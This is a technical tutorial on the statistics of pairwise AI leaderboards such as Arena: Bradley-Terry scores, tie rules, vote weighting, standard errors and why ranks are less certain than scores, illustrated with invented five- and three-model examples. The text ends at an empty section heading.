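# How certain are leaderboard ranks? From Bradley-Terry score intervals to confidence sets for rank positions

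## Scores, ranks and a five-model example

A pairwise leaderboard ranks AI models by asking people to choose between two answers. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or calls it a tie. Software turns the votes into a score for each model, puts an interval around each score and lists the models from highest to lowest. The best-known pairwise leaderboard opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and now belongs to a company called Arena. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, and the top ten models scored between 1,501 and 1,527 points.

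Most readers remember the order in such a table and forget the scores. The order is a different kind of quantity from a score with an interval around it, and it can be much less certain than the scores look.

### From votes to scores

The usual route from votes to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. It gives each AI model a Bradley-Terry score ("score" for short), chosen so that the log-odds of one model beating another equal the difference of their scores. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, then

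P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A gap of 0 means that A wins 50% of the time, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Nobody observes the scores, so one has to work backwards from the votes. The standard method is maximum likelihood: pick the scores under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, goes through the steps. For any trial set of scores the formula gives each vote a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole record. That product is far too small for a computer to store (20,000 even-odds votes already give about 10^−6021), so one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum without moving the best scores. The fitted scores are those that maximise

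the sum, over all votes, of ln σ(score of winner − score of loser), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A tie enters as half a win and half a loss.

In this sum, each vote pulls the winner's score up and the loser's score down by the same amount. That amount is the probability of the opposite result under the current scores, so an upset pulls harder than an expected win. The pulls cancel when every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So if every pair has met equally often, sorting by score gives the same list as sorting by total wins. The Bradley-Terry model is more useful when some pairs have met often and others never, because it can compare A with D through B and C. Fang and colleagues note that this requires a chain of comparisons between any two models.

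A Bradley-Terry fit treats each model's strength as fixed, so the order in which votes arrive makes no difference. Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game, so recent games weigh more than old ones. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS explained that it switched to Bradley-Terry because it had the entire history of votes and most of its models did not change. Companies can still alter a model without renaming it, so LMSYS began to score dated versions of GPT-4 separately. Two of them came out 49 points apart, although LMSYS could not rule out that its voters had changed in the meantime.

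A second assumption is that one score per model is enough to describe all the win rates. Five models form ten pairs, so there are ten win rates, but the fit describes them with only four independent score differences. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of scores can reproduce the win rates.

### Rating points and the missing zero

Few leaderboards print scores in this raw form. They print rating points, the scale of chess ratings, on which a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one. Scores in natural logarithms, like those above, become rating points when one multiplies them by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adds any convenient constant. In points the win probability reads

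P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

Arena says it converts scores by multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and calls this "purely cosmetic". The predictions are the same on either scale, provided the reader knows which scale is used. Multiplying by 400 works with the chess formula if the scores are base-ten logarithms, but if they are natural logarithms, the gaps will be 2.3 times too wide. Scale AI also converts its Bradley-Terry scores to an Elo scale before sorting them.

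Between closely matched models, each additional rating point raises the expected win rate by about 0.14 percentage points. In the LMSYS table of December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 64 points above the June version of GPT-4, which gives it an expected win rate of 59% against that model. In November 2026, the leader was 7 points ahead of the runner-up, which gives an expected win rate of 51.0%.

The added constant is arbitrary, however many votes are collected. Win probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so raising every model by 50 points changes neither the probabilities nor the likelihood of the votes. The votes identify only the gaps between models. Analysts set the level by convention, either by making the scores sum to zero or by fixing one reference model at zero. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out Arena's statistics, fixes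 a reference model. A rating of 1507 on its own is therefore not a measure of quality, and comparing it with a 1507 from another leaderboard is a mistake.

### Five models and 20,000 votes

The rest of the argument uses an invented leaderboard of five models, A to E. Each of the ten pairs has 2,000 votes, so there are 20,000 votes in all and each model takes part in 8,000. By convention, the five scores average 1500. Leaving ties aside, the scores determine how many of its 8,000 votes each model won.

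| Model | Score (rating points) | Distance from the mean | Wins in 8,000 votes | Raw rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1512 | +12 | 4,172 | 1 |
| B | 1507 | +7 | 4,101 | 2 |
| C | 1501 | +1 | 4,014 | 3 |
| D | 1499 | −1 | 3,986 | 4 |
| E | 1481 | −19 | 3,727 | 5 |

The 5-point gap between A and B implies that A wins about 50.7% of their contests, or about 1,014 votes out of 2,000. C and D are closer, at 50.3%. Even the widest gap, the 31 points between A and E, implies that A wins only 54.4% of the time, so a person who tried both models a few times probably couldn't tell which one ranked higher.

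The example's tight spacing is realistic. On Arena's November list, the third and fourth models share a rating of 1,512, and the sixth through tenth are all rated between 1,501 and 1,504.

### Why a rank is not like a score

Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose true score is higher. If two models tie for best, both have rank 1 and the next model has rank 3. The true scores are unknown, so a leaderboard shows the raw rank, which is a model's position when the models are sorted by estimated score. LMArena, as Arena called itself at the time, gives each model a unique raw rank and describes the resulting list as its best estimate of the true ranking. Raw ranks can differ greatly from true ranks. If all five models in the example were equally good, every true rank would be 1, but the sorted table would almost certainly still run from 1 to 5.

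Written out, the definition is

rank of A = 1 + the number of models k for which (score of k − score of A) is positive.

A model's rank is found by counting the signs of the differences between its score and the other models' scores, so the sizes of those differences don't affect it. The rank of A depends on four signs in the five-model example, and a model's rank on a leaderboard of 427 models depends on 426.

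Because a rank is a count of signs, it changes in jumps even when the scores change smoothly. If we switch the 2,000 votes between A and B one at a time from A to B, each switch lowers A's score by about 0.07 points and raises B's by the same amount. The first 35 switches change no ranks. The 36th gives B 4,137 total wins to A's 4,136, and the two models swap ranks, although this switch moves the scores no more than the earlier ones did.

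How far a model's score can move before its rank changes depends on how close the neighbouring scores are. If the other scores stay fixed, E can gain 17 points and remain fifth, while a gain of just over 2 points moves D from fourth place to third. The same error in a score may therefore change a model's rank at one position in the table but not at another. More votes shrink the errors in the scores, but a given reduction in those errors does not make the ranks more precise by a fixed number of places.

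This also means we cannot attach a "plus or minus" to a rank as we do to a score. The usual interval relies on small errors in the data producing small, roughly proportional errors in the estimate. But near a tie, where readers would want an interval, a rank stays fixed while the scores change slightly, then jumps when one score passes another.

### Standard errors and coverage

The 20,000 votes are a sample, and other visitors with other requests would have produced somewhat different totals and scores. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of its estimates over many repetitions of the same vote collection. Analysts compute it by formula or by the bootstrap. The formula is often for a "sandwich" standard error, which remains valid under some departures from the Bradley-Terry model. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the votes and refits the scores.

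When the five models' scores are centred on their mean, the standard error is about 3.1 points for each score and about 4.9 for the difference between two scores. If the leaderboard had instead fixed A at 1512 as its reference, the same votes would give A a standard error of zero and B one of about 4.9. The standard error of a difference does not depend on the choice of reference.

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed recipe computes from the sample. In large samples the recipe for a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here means plus or minus 6.1 points. That gives these score intervals:

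- A: 1506 to 1518
- B: 1501 to 1513
- C: 1495 to 1507
- D: 1493 to 1505
- E: 1475 to 1487

Intervals about this wide are common in practice. Among the first ten models on Arena's list in mid-November 2026, the margins ranged from 3 points for a model with 84,375 votes to 10 points for one with 4,273.

The 95% is the coverage of the method used to compute the intervals, meaning the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. If we collected 20,000 votes many times and computed an interval for A each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain A's true score, but we couldn't tell whether any particular one did.

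The 95% coverage for A alone does not extend to the whole table, because each of the five intervals has its own 5% chance of missing the true score. If the misses were independent, all five intervals would be right together only 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power), and however the misses depend on each other, the figure cannot fall below 75%. With separate 95% intervals for 427 models, about 21 should be expected to miss, and there is no way to see which. A guarantee for all the quantities at once requires a method designed to provide it, which usually gives wider intervals. Chiang and colleagues use such a method to turn scores into an approximate ranking, starting from a region that contains the entire list of true scores with the stated probability.

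The same choice arises for ranks. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), a software package for inference about ranks, distinguishes marginal confidence sets from simultaneous ones. A marginal set of positions contains one chosen model's true rank with, say, 95% probability, which is what a developer needs when asking only about its own model. Simultaneous sets, one per model, all contain their models' true ranks at once with that probability. Someone who publishes the full table and invites people to read any line of it needs simultaneous sets.

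Ranks are more complicated than scores because even a claim about one model's rank involves several comparisons. "A is first" means that A is above B, C, D and E, so it is false if any one of those comparisons is wrong. The table above gives the order A, B, C, D, E, with a standard error of 3.1 points on each score and 4.9 on each difference. Which parts of that order do the 20,000 votes establish, and which ranks could each model still hold?

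## Deciding which ranking to estimate and weighting the votes to match

Someone has to define the ranking before the 20,000 votes can be used to estimate it. Real preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the "true" scores depend on which comparisons they are meant to describe. If preferences did follow it exactly, every pair of models and every kind of request would give the same scores, and this choice wouldn't matter.

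Suppose we knew the exact win rates of three invented models, X, Y and Z, from unlimited votes. X beats Y 52% of the time, X beats Z 60% and Y beats Z 66%. No three Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all of these rates, because scores that fit the X-Y and Y-Z rates would have X beating Z 68% of the time.

Win rates like these arise easily when a model's strength varies from one request to the next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates four such models. On an average request, the first model would beat the second 73% of the time. But the first model's strength varies much more between requests, which pulls its win rates towards 50%. Over all requests, the second model's best-fitting score is about 16 points higher than the first's.

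"Best-fitting" is how statisticians rescue the idea of a true score. They take the likelihood from the previous section and replace the sum over collected votes with an average over an imagined endless supply of them. The true scores are those that maximise

the average of ln σ(score of winner − score of loser) over a chosen mix of pairs and prompts.

LMSYS defined its scores this way in 2024 and by default gave every pair the same share of the mix. Arena, in its later account of an extended version of the model, asks only for "some joint distribution" of comparisons. The choice matters, as the three models show:

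| Mix of comparisons | First place | Lead over the other of X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally | Y | 4.7 points |
| 80% X–Y, 10% X–Z, 10% Y–Z | X | 10.7 points |
| X–Y only (Z not in the field) | X | 13.9 points |
| All pairs equally, with a second copy of Z | Y | 14.4 points |

X wins both of its contests, but Y ranks first when all three pairs have equal numbers of votes, because Y beats Z by a larger margin than X does. X ranks first once the X–Y pair has more than 1.5 times as many votes as each of the other pairs. Collecting more votes in the 80–10–10 proportions only brings the fit closer to a 10.7-point lead for X.

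### Pairs, models and prompts

Giving every pair of models equal weight is the usual choice and a reasonable default. As Sargent and colleagues point out, the definition of the ranking then stays the same when the platform changes how it chooses pairs. Otherwise, such a change could reorder the models on the leaderboard.

However, equal weighting gives weak models a lot of influence when the list is long. The 427 models on Arena's November list form 90,951 pairs, and only 45 of those are between two of the first ten models. Under equal weights, a leader's score therefore depends mostly on how it does against models far below it. Someone choosing among the top few would probably learn more from a mix restricted to strong models, which is also mathematically permissible.

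The choice of which models to include also changes the mix. In the table, removing Z puts X first, and entering Z twice triples Y's lead. A company that submits several near-identical versions of one model could unintentionally shift the order of its competitors in the same way.

The fit can include models that are not on the list readers see. LMArena (2025) lists only generally available models, but its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) explains that battles against delisted models stay in the calculation because they still carry information about the listed ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, reports that the platform showed proprietary models more often than open-weight ones and removed fewer of them. Weights can correct the unequal sampling, but they cannot replace the battles that were missed because a model was removed.

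The ranking also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose that X leads Y by 60 points on coding requests and trails it by 40 points on everything else. X wins most of their contests if coding makes up more than about 40% of the requests, and loses most of them otherwise. Neither ranking is more correct, and if a leaderboard uses whatever prompts its visitors type, their mix of requests determines which one it reports.

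The leaderboard's operator also partly determines the weighting by filtering votes. LMArena, which strengthened its duplicate filter in July 2025, limits how many votes it keeps on its most repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, which account for less than 4%.

A larger change came in May 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles and would now count those votes. The requests in these chats are longer and harder and involve more coding, so the mix of prompts behind the scores shifted. Arena also found two biases in the new votes: voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry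 fit to keep both out of the scores. This is sensible, but it is another decision about what the scores describe, which is now preferences with those two effects removed.

### Three ways to treat a tie

Visitors who can't choose may press "tie" or "both are bad". Ties are common, and Sargent and colleagues set their simulated tie rate at about 27.5% to roughly match Arena's. An analyst can drop ties, count each as half a win for both sides, or model them as a third outcome.

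Dropping ties looks harmless, since between two models it never changes who is ahead. With three models it can. The following outcomes are consistent with the win rates above, if a tie counts as half a win:

| Pair | First wins | Tie | Second wins | Win rate of first, tie as half | Win rate of first, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X–Y | 42% | 20% | 38% | 52% | 52.5% |
| X–Z | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 66.7% |
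| Y–Z | 59% | 14% | 27% | 66% | 68.6% |

Counting ties as half-wins and weighting all pairs equally puts Y 4.7 points ahead of X, as before. Dropping the ties but keeping the equal weights puts X 7.4 points ahead of Y. X often ties with Z, and dropping those ties removes the evidence that Z is close to X in strength.

The tie rule also changes the size of the gaps between scores. If 27.5% of a pair's votes are ties and the remaining votes split 60 to 40, the gap is 70 points when ties are dropped and 51 points when each tie counts as half a win for both models. Two leaderboards with different tie rules will therefore show different gaps even if they have the same voters.

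The third option goes back to Rao and Kupper, who in 1967 added a threshold η to the model. If d is again the score of A minus the score of B, then

P(A wins) = σ(d − η) and P(B wins) = σ(−d − η),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. A voter in this model notices a difference only when it exceeds the threshold. For two equal models to tie 27.5% of the time, η has to be about 0.56, or 98 rating points. Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie proportional to e^(d/2), e^(−d/2) and a constant ν. In both, ties become rarer as the gap between the models grows. Fitted to the table above with equal weight per pair, both versions put Y first, in agreement with the half-win rule.

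One threshold for all pairs is too rigid for chatbot votes. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues fitted both versions to Chatbot Arena data and got errors above 10% on the ties. They then let the threshold differ by pair. A free threshold for every pair would risk overfitting, so they built each one by adding a contribution from each of the two models. This cut the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a comparable amount.

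Modeling ties more accurately is useful for predicting them. For a ranking, counting a tie as half a win is easier to defend, because it uses every vote and the resulting target has a plain meaning (the share of points a model takes, with one point per win and half a point per tie). Publishers should avoid mixing tie rules without realizing it. The one-model chats that Arena turns into battles offer a "skip" instead of a tie, and Arena discards the skips, so those votes contain no ties.

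### Weighting each vote

Platforms rarely sample pairs evenly, and often for good reasons, such as learning about a new model quickly. If the target gives all pairs equal weight and the sampling doesn't, inverse-probability weighting closes the difference. It divides each vote's weight by the probability P with which the platform would have chosen that vote's pair at that moment. The fitted scores are then those that maximise

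the sum, over all votes, of (1/P) × ln σ(score of winner − score of loser).

A pair sampled with probability P supplies a share P of the votes. Weighting each of those votes by 1/P gives every pair the same total weight in the long run, and weighting by q/P instead gives the pair a chosen share q of the total weight.

For the three models, take 10,000 votes in the 80–10–10 proportions, with the win rates exactly as given:

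| Pair | Votes | Weight per vote | Total weight | Weighted wins of the first | Weighted wins of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X–Y | 8,000 | 1.25 | 10,000 | 5,200 | 4,800 |
| X–Z | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Y–Z | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 6,600 | 3,400 |

X now has 11,200 weighted wins and Y has 11,400. Y returns to first place with its 4.7-point lead. In the five-model leaderboard, each pair has 2,000 votes, so all the weights are equal and weighting doesn't change the scores.

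Weighting reduces precision because a few votes now account for much of the total weight. It raises the standard error of the gap between X and Y from 3.8 points to 5.8. With the same 10,000 votes spread evenly, it would have been 5.0. LMArena saw the same effect when it introduced a reweighting scheme in July 2025, and warned that wider intervals would produce more ties in its ranking.

The unweighted fit has a smaller standard error, but it ranks the wrong model first when judged against the equal-pairs target. It puts X ahead by 10.7 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 18 points, which excludes zero. Further votes would narrow the interval without correcting the ranking.

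### What happens to coverage without weights

Sargent and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong in a setting closer to a real leaderboard. They took ten language models' answers to about 64,000 prompts and had a reward model, a program that scores answers, judge them in place of human voters. The reward model could judge every pair on every prompt, so they could compute the target by fitting the language models' scores to all possible comparisons. They then ran 1,000 trials of 10,000 votes each, under four rules for choosing pairs, and computed nominal 90% intervals for all 45 differences between models. The table gives the worst coverage among the 45.

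| Rule for choosing pairs | What it favours | Lowest coverage, unweighted | Lowest coverage, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Pairs among the current top five | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty-driven | Pairs with close estimated scores | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Arena's 2024 rule | Pairs where one more vote narrows the interval most | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule | Models in the top 30% | 0.72 | 0.88 |

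Under every rule, one vote in ten went to a pair drawn at random. The greedy rule still made a pair from the top five about 40 times as likely as any other pair, and without weighting the votes, at least one of its 90% intervals missed the true value more than half the time. The variant of the 2025 rule is milder. It triples the sampling weight of each top model, which makes a pair of top models about seven times as likely as a pair of lower ones, but the lowest coverage still fell to 0.72.

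The 2024 rule avoids this problem because it chooses pairs by the benefit of one more vote, which falls quickly as a pair's votes accumulate. A pair with four times the votes of another is about an eighth as likely to come up next, so the counts stay nearly even and weighting the votes has little effect.

Sampling error could explain much of the shortfall in the weighted figures of 0.87 and 0.88. With 1,000 trials, each estimated coverage has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the lowest of 45 such estimates would typically be near 0.88 even if every interval had exactly 90% coverage. The voters are simulated, though, and real voters may depart from the Bradley-Terry model by more or less than a reward model does, so the loss of coverage on a live site could be larger or smaller. The paper's main contribution is an estimator that adds AI judges' predictions to the human votes,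 but the comparison above needs only the votes.

The guarantee behind the weighted intervals requires every pair's chance of selection to stay above a fixed positive minimum and to settle down over time. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can have errors that shrink at the usual rate of one over the square root of the total number of votes. They also assume that requests keep coming from the same distribution, an assumption that a change like Arena's in May 2026 would break.

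A leaderboard that has run for years can't fully meet the first assumption. A model that the operator withdrew in 2024 could never be compared directly with one released in 2026. Arena's 9.2 million votes average roughly 100 per pair, but pairs like this have none, and weighting can't make up for missing votes. The leaderboard orders these models through chains of comparisons with other models, so their order depends on the Bradley-Terry model being roughly right.

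### What Arena reweights

LMSYS used the 1/P formula in its 2024 paper. The later scheme uses observed counts instead, and LMArena says it weights battles "inversely proportionally to how frequently they appear". When LMArena published the software behind its leaderboards, it described this weighting as fair treatment for models with fewer battles. LMArena doesn't say in either description whether it counts battles per pair of models or per model, and the two methods can give different weights.

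Weighting by pair puts Y ahead in the three-model case above. Dividing each vote by both its models' battle counts (9,000 each for X and Y, 2,000 for Z) instead keeps X ahead by 1.7 points, because the X–Y votes still have 1.8 times the total weight of either other pair, above the threshold of 1.5.

Anyone who reuses the package should therefore read the weighting code first and set the weights deliberately. The short example that comes with LMArena's *Arena-Rank* computes ratings from raw votes without setting any weights. Weights based on each pair's vote count work well when every pair gets the same kinds of requests. If the platform sends coding requests mainly to certain models, the chance that two models are paired depends on the request, and the weights are right only if they use that probability at the time of each vote. Outsiders can't reconstruct it from a published file of votes,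 so the operator has to record it when the vote comes in.

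## Computing standard errors for the scores

Weighting sets which scores the fit estimates, and the standard error measures how far an estimate from a typical sample of votes is from those scores. Calculating the standard error with a formula is faster than bootstrapping, and the formula also shows what determines a leaderboard's precision.

### From one vote to a covariance matrix

Take one vote between models i and j. Let d be the score of i minus the score of j, let p = σ(d) be the fitted probability that i wins, and let h be the result: 1 if i won, 0 if j won, ½ for a tie. The vote's loss is its log-likelihood with the sign reversed:

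loss = −h ln p − (1 − h) ln(1 − p).

As d grows, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of the loss with respect to d is

−h(1 − p) + (1 − h)p = p − h.

The gradient of the vote's loss therefore has p − h as its entry for model i, h − p for model j, and zero for every other model. If A has a 50.7% chance of beating B and wins, A's entry is −0.493 and B's is +0.493.

Differentiating again gives p(1 − p), and h drops out. In matrix form, the vote adds p(1 − p) to the diagonal cells of i and j and subtracts it from the two cells where i and j cross. Adding up all the votes gives the Hessian H. If n votes compare i with j, then

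- the cell where i and j cross is −n·p(1 − p), and
- the diagonal cell of i is the sum of n·p(1 − p) over all of i's opponents.

A matrix built like this is called a weighted graph Laplacian. The models are points, a line joins any two that have been compared, and each line has the weight n·p(1 − p). A vote between equal models adds 0.25 to the line's weight, while a vote that one side had a 90% chance of winning adds only 0.09, because a lopsided contest gives less information about the gap between the two scores.

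The Hessian turns noise in the votes into error in the scores. At the true scores the gradients of all the votes would cancel on average, but in any real sample they leave a remainder G. The fit moves the scores until the remainder is gone, and since the gradient changes at the rate H, the movement is about −H⁻¹G. The covariance matrix of the fitted scores is therefore approximately

H⁻¹ V H⁻¹, where V is the covariance matrix of G.

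If the Bradley-Terry model is true and the votes are independent, h has variance p(1 − p). V then equals H, and the formula reduces to H⁻¹, the model-based covariance.

The votes identify only the differences between scores, so each row of H sums to zero and H has no inverse. With a reference model, one deletes that model's row and column and inverts the remaining matrix. With K scores centred on their mean, one computes (H + U)⁻¹ − U, where every entry of U is 1/K.

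### The standard errors of the five models

In the five-model leaderboard every pair has 2,000 votes and every win rate is near one half, so each line weighs about 2,000 × 0.25 = 500. (The exact weights run from 496 for A and E to just under 500 for C and D.) H has 2,000 in each diagonal cell and −500 everywhere else. For any balanced design with n votes per pair, K models and win rates near one half, the inverse has a simple form:

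- variance of a centred score = 4(K − 1)/(nK²)
- covariance of two centred scores = −4/(nK²)
- variance of a difference = 8/(nK)

The third line is twice the first minus twice the second. With n = 2,000 and K = 5, the variance of a score is 0.00032, so its standard error is 0.0179, or 3.1 rating points. The variance of a difference is 8/10,000 = 0.0008, so its standard error is 4.9 points. Using the exact weights gives the same point values to one decimal place.

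Much of that precision comes from votes that did not pair A with B. The direct votes alone would give a standard error of 7.8 points. The rest of the information comes through C, D and E, and it combines as conductances do in an electrical circuit, with each line's weight as its conductance. The direct line contributes 500 and each of the three two-step routes contributes 250, for a total of 1,250. The variance is 1/1,250 = 0.0008, as before. So 60% of the evidence on A against B is indirect and relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

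For a fixed total of N votes, the variance of a difference is 4(K − 1)/N, which grows with the number of models K. Spreading the same 20,000 votes evenly over ten models instead of five would raise the standard error of a gap from 4.9 points to 7.4.

### The sandwich

The sandwich standard error measures the scatter of the votes from the data, whereas the inverse Hessian takes it from the model. The estimate of V is the sum, over all votes, of the outer product of each vote's gradient with itself, where the gradient is first multiplied by the vote's weight if it has one. The sandwich covariance is then H⁻¹VH⁻¹. LMSYS relied on results by Huber (1967) and White (1982), which show that even when the model is wrong, the fitted scores are approximately normal in large samples, with this covariance. In that case, the intervals are for the model's best-fitting scores.

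For independent, unweighted votes without ties, it is easy to work out how far the two versions can drift apart. If a pair's true win rate is q and the fitted rate is p, the average squared residual is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p).

The inverse Hessian uses only the first term. The second vanishes when the model fits (q = p), but also when the fitted contest is even (p = ½). At the top of a leaderboard, where most win rates are close to 50%, even a badly fitting model barely changes the standard errors. The sandwich earns its place for more mundane reasons:

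| Gap and data | Inverse Hessian | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| X–Y, 10,000 votes spread evenly, win rates that no scores can fit | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| X–Y, 80–10–10 votes with inverse-probability weights | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |
| A–B in the five-model example, if 27.5% of votes were ties | 4.9 points | 4.2 points |

The first row uses the three models whose win rates fit no set of scores, and the misfit makes no visible difference. In the second row, the weights of 1.25 and 10 add up to 30,000, so the inverse Hessian is computed as if there were 30,000 votes instead of 10,000. Rescaling the weights to average 1 would raise its standard error to 5.0, which is still too small. The sandwich estimator gives 5.8 with or without rescaling.

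Ties have the opposite effect. When two models are equally strong, a tie counted as half a win equals the fitted value and adds no scatter, but the inverse Hessian still includes the variance of a coin toss for it. With 27.5% ties, the resulting standard errors are about 17% too large. Some programs enter a tie as two rows, a win and a loss at half weight each. This doesn't change the scores, but the sandwich estimator must add the two rows' gradients before squaring, or it will overstate the scatter.

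### The bootstrap

The bootstrap gets to the same place without the algebra:

1. Draw votes at random from the record, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each vote keeps its two models, its result and its weight.
2. Fit the scores to the new sample, with the same convention for their level. If the weights depend on observed vote counts, recompute them first.
3. Save the scores and repeat, say, 1,000 times.
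4. Take the standard deviation of each model's saved scores as its standard error.

The number of repetitions matters more for the ends of an interval than for the standard error. With 1,000 repetitions, rerunning the procedure would typically move each end of A's interval by about a quarter of a point. With 100, each end would typically move by about 0.8 points, enough to change the rounded figures in a published table.

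Two common methods turn the resampled scores into a 95% interval. The percentile interval runs from their 2.5th percentile to their 97.5th. The pivot interval assumes that the resampled scores scatter around the estimate as the estimate scatters around the true score, and it runs from 2 × estimate − (97.5th percentile) to 2 × estimate − (2.5th percentile). If the resampled scores reach far above the estimate, the estimate could be far above the true score, so the pivot interval extends further down.

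The two intervals coincide when the saved scores are symmetric around the estimate. In the five-model example, both run from about 1506 to 1518 for A. They differ when there are few votes. Suppose a new model F has won 16 of 20 votes against opponents whose scores we know to be 1500, which gives it an estimated score of 1741.

| Method | 95% interval for F |
|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 1550 to 1931 |
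| Percentile bootstrap | 1570 to 2012 |
| Pivot bootstrap | 1470 to 1911 |
| Exact binomial interval | 1544 to 1986 |

The exact interval extends further above the estimate than below it, because very high win rates correspond to very large scores. The percentile interval is also longer above the estimate, but the pivot interval is incorrectly longer below it. With this little data, an exact method is better than any of the other three.

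The main objection to the bootstrap used to be that it was slow. The five-model record has only 20 possible outcomes (ten pairs, two winners each), so one can draw 20 new counts from a multinomial distribution instead of drawing 20,000 votes. Clayton used this trick, along with several others, to cut Chatbot Arena's rating calculation from 19 minutes to 8 seconds. The drawback is that a table of counts does not record who cast each vote.

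### When one person casts many votes

The calculations so far treat each vote as an independent draw, but votes from the same user are not independent. Someone who likes long answers, for example, tends to favor them in every vote. In January 2024 LMSYS had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 per user, but some users voted far more often. To test its abuse detection, LMSYS picked 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each.

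A single pair shows the size of the problem. Suppose that A and B are equally good overall, but half of all users pick A 60% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time. With 2,000 votes, the standard error of A's win rate depends on who cast them:

| Who casts the 2,000 votes | Standard error of A's win rate |
|---|---|
| 2,000 users, one vote each | 1.1 percentage points |
| About 740 users, two or three votes each | 1.2 |
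| 748 users with two votes each, 7 users with 72 each | 1.5 |
| 40 users, 50 votes each | 1.9 |

The second and third rows have nearly the same average number of votes per user, but in the third, seven people supply a quarter of the votes. A few heavy users therefore matter much more than you would expect from the average. On a real platform, one user's votes are spread over many pairs, which weakens the effect on any single pair. The votes would still be correlated across pairs if the user preferred one company's style.

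A small change to either method fixes this. The sandwich can sum each user's gradients before multiplying the total by itself, so that V sums over users instead of votes. The bootstrap can draw users with replacement and take all of each drawn user's votes. Both methods need a user identifier in the vote file. The IP addresses LMSYS used for its abuse check would work, though one person with two addresses would count as two users.

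Prompts can create the same dependence, especially in tests that send a fixed list of prompts to every model. Suppose that the 20,000 votes came from 2,000 prompts, with all ten pairs compared on each, and that the judge was consistent, so that if it preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C. The ten votes on each prompt would then amount to a single ordering of five answers. If the models were about equally good, the variance of a score gap would double, raising its standard error from 4.9 points to 6.9. Detecting this increase requires resampling whole prompts rather than individual votes.

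When both users and prompts repeat, one can compute V with users as the groups, add V with prompts as the groups, and subtract V with each combination of user and prompt as a group. All of these methods need many groups. With 40 users, the estimate of V is itself unreliable, even if those users cast a million votes.

### From the 2024 comparison to Arena-Rank

In 2024, LMSYS compared the pivot bootstrap with the sandwich on simulated votes and on a replay of 213,576 real votes from the site. The intervals from the two methods often looked identical. The sandwich intervals were wider in small samples but more stable, and in large samples they were slightly narrower than the bootstrap's.

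Both methods had a coverage of 1 in the replay, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The true scores behind real votes are unknown, so LMSYS checked the intervals against the scores fitted to the complete data. It also used the wider intervals meant to cover all the models at once.

The simulation tests coverage better because its true scores are known. LMSYS drew scores at random from a range about 174 rating points wide, generated votes from them and computed ordinary intervals for one model at a time. Coverage was close to the nominal level, and the widths of the two kinds of interval were almost identical. In a related simulation with 20 trials per setting, coverage stayed near the target regardless of the number of models, while the intervals widened as models were added, as the formula 4(K − 1)/N predicts.

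These results justify using either method when votes are independent and the model is right. The plain inverse Hessian would have worked just as well under those conditions. The simulation doesn't cover repeat voters, which are probably the bigger risk on a public site.

LMSYS chose the sandwich estimator because it gives smaller intervals in large samples, but LMArena's old public code still used the bootstrap. When LMArena released its Arena-Rank package, it listed "closed-form confidence intervals instead of the bootstrap" among the improvements over that code. This change and others made the calculation more than 30 times faster.

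The package's example fits ratings to a public set of roughly 140,000 votes. The top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a rating of 1124.07, a variance of 10.85 and an interval from 1117.61 to 1130.53. The interval is the rating plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which is an ordinary 95% interval for a single model's score, not adjusted for the number of models on the list. An earlier preview of the same model has a variance of 65.67, so its interval is wider, at about 32 points compared with 13.

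LMArena's announcement does not specify which closed form the package uses, and its description fits both the inverse Hessian and the sandwich. The two can differ a lot on data with many ties or uneven weights, as the table above shows, so anyone who reuses the package should check which one it computes. The example also prints variances without covariances, and calculating the variance of a gap between two scores requires both.

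A closed form is the better default for a published leaderboard because it gives the same answer every time and produces all the covariances at once. The bootstrap is still worth running occasionally to check the code, since the two methods will probably disagree if a hand-written Hessian contains an error.

### Perfect records, missing links and new models

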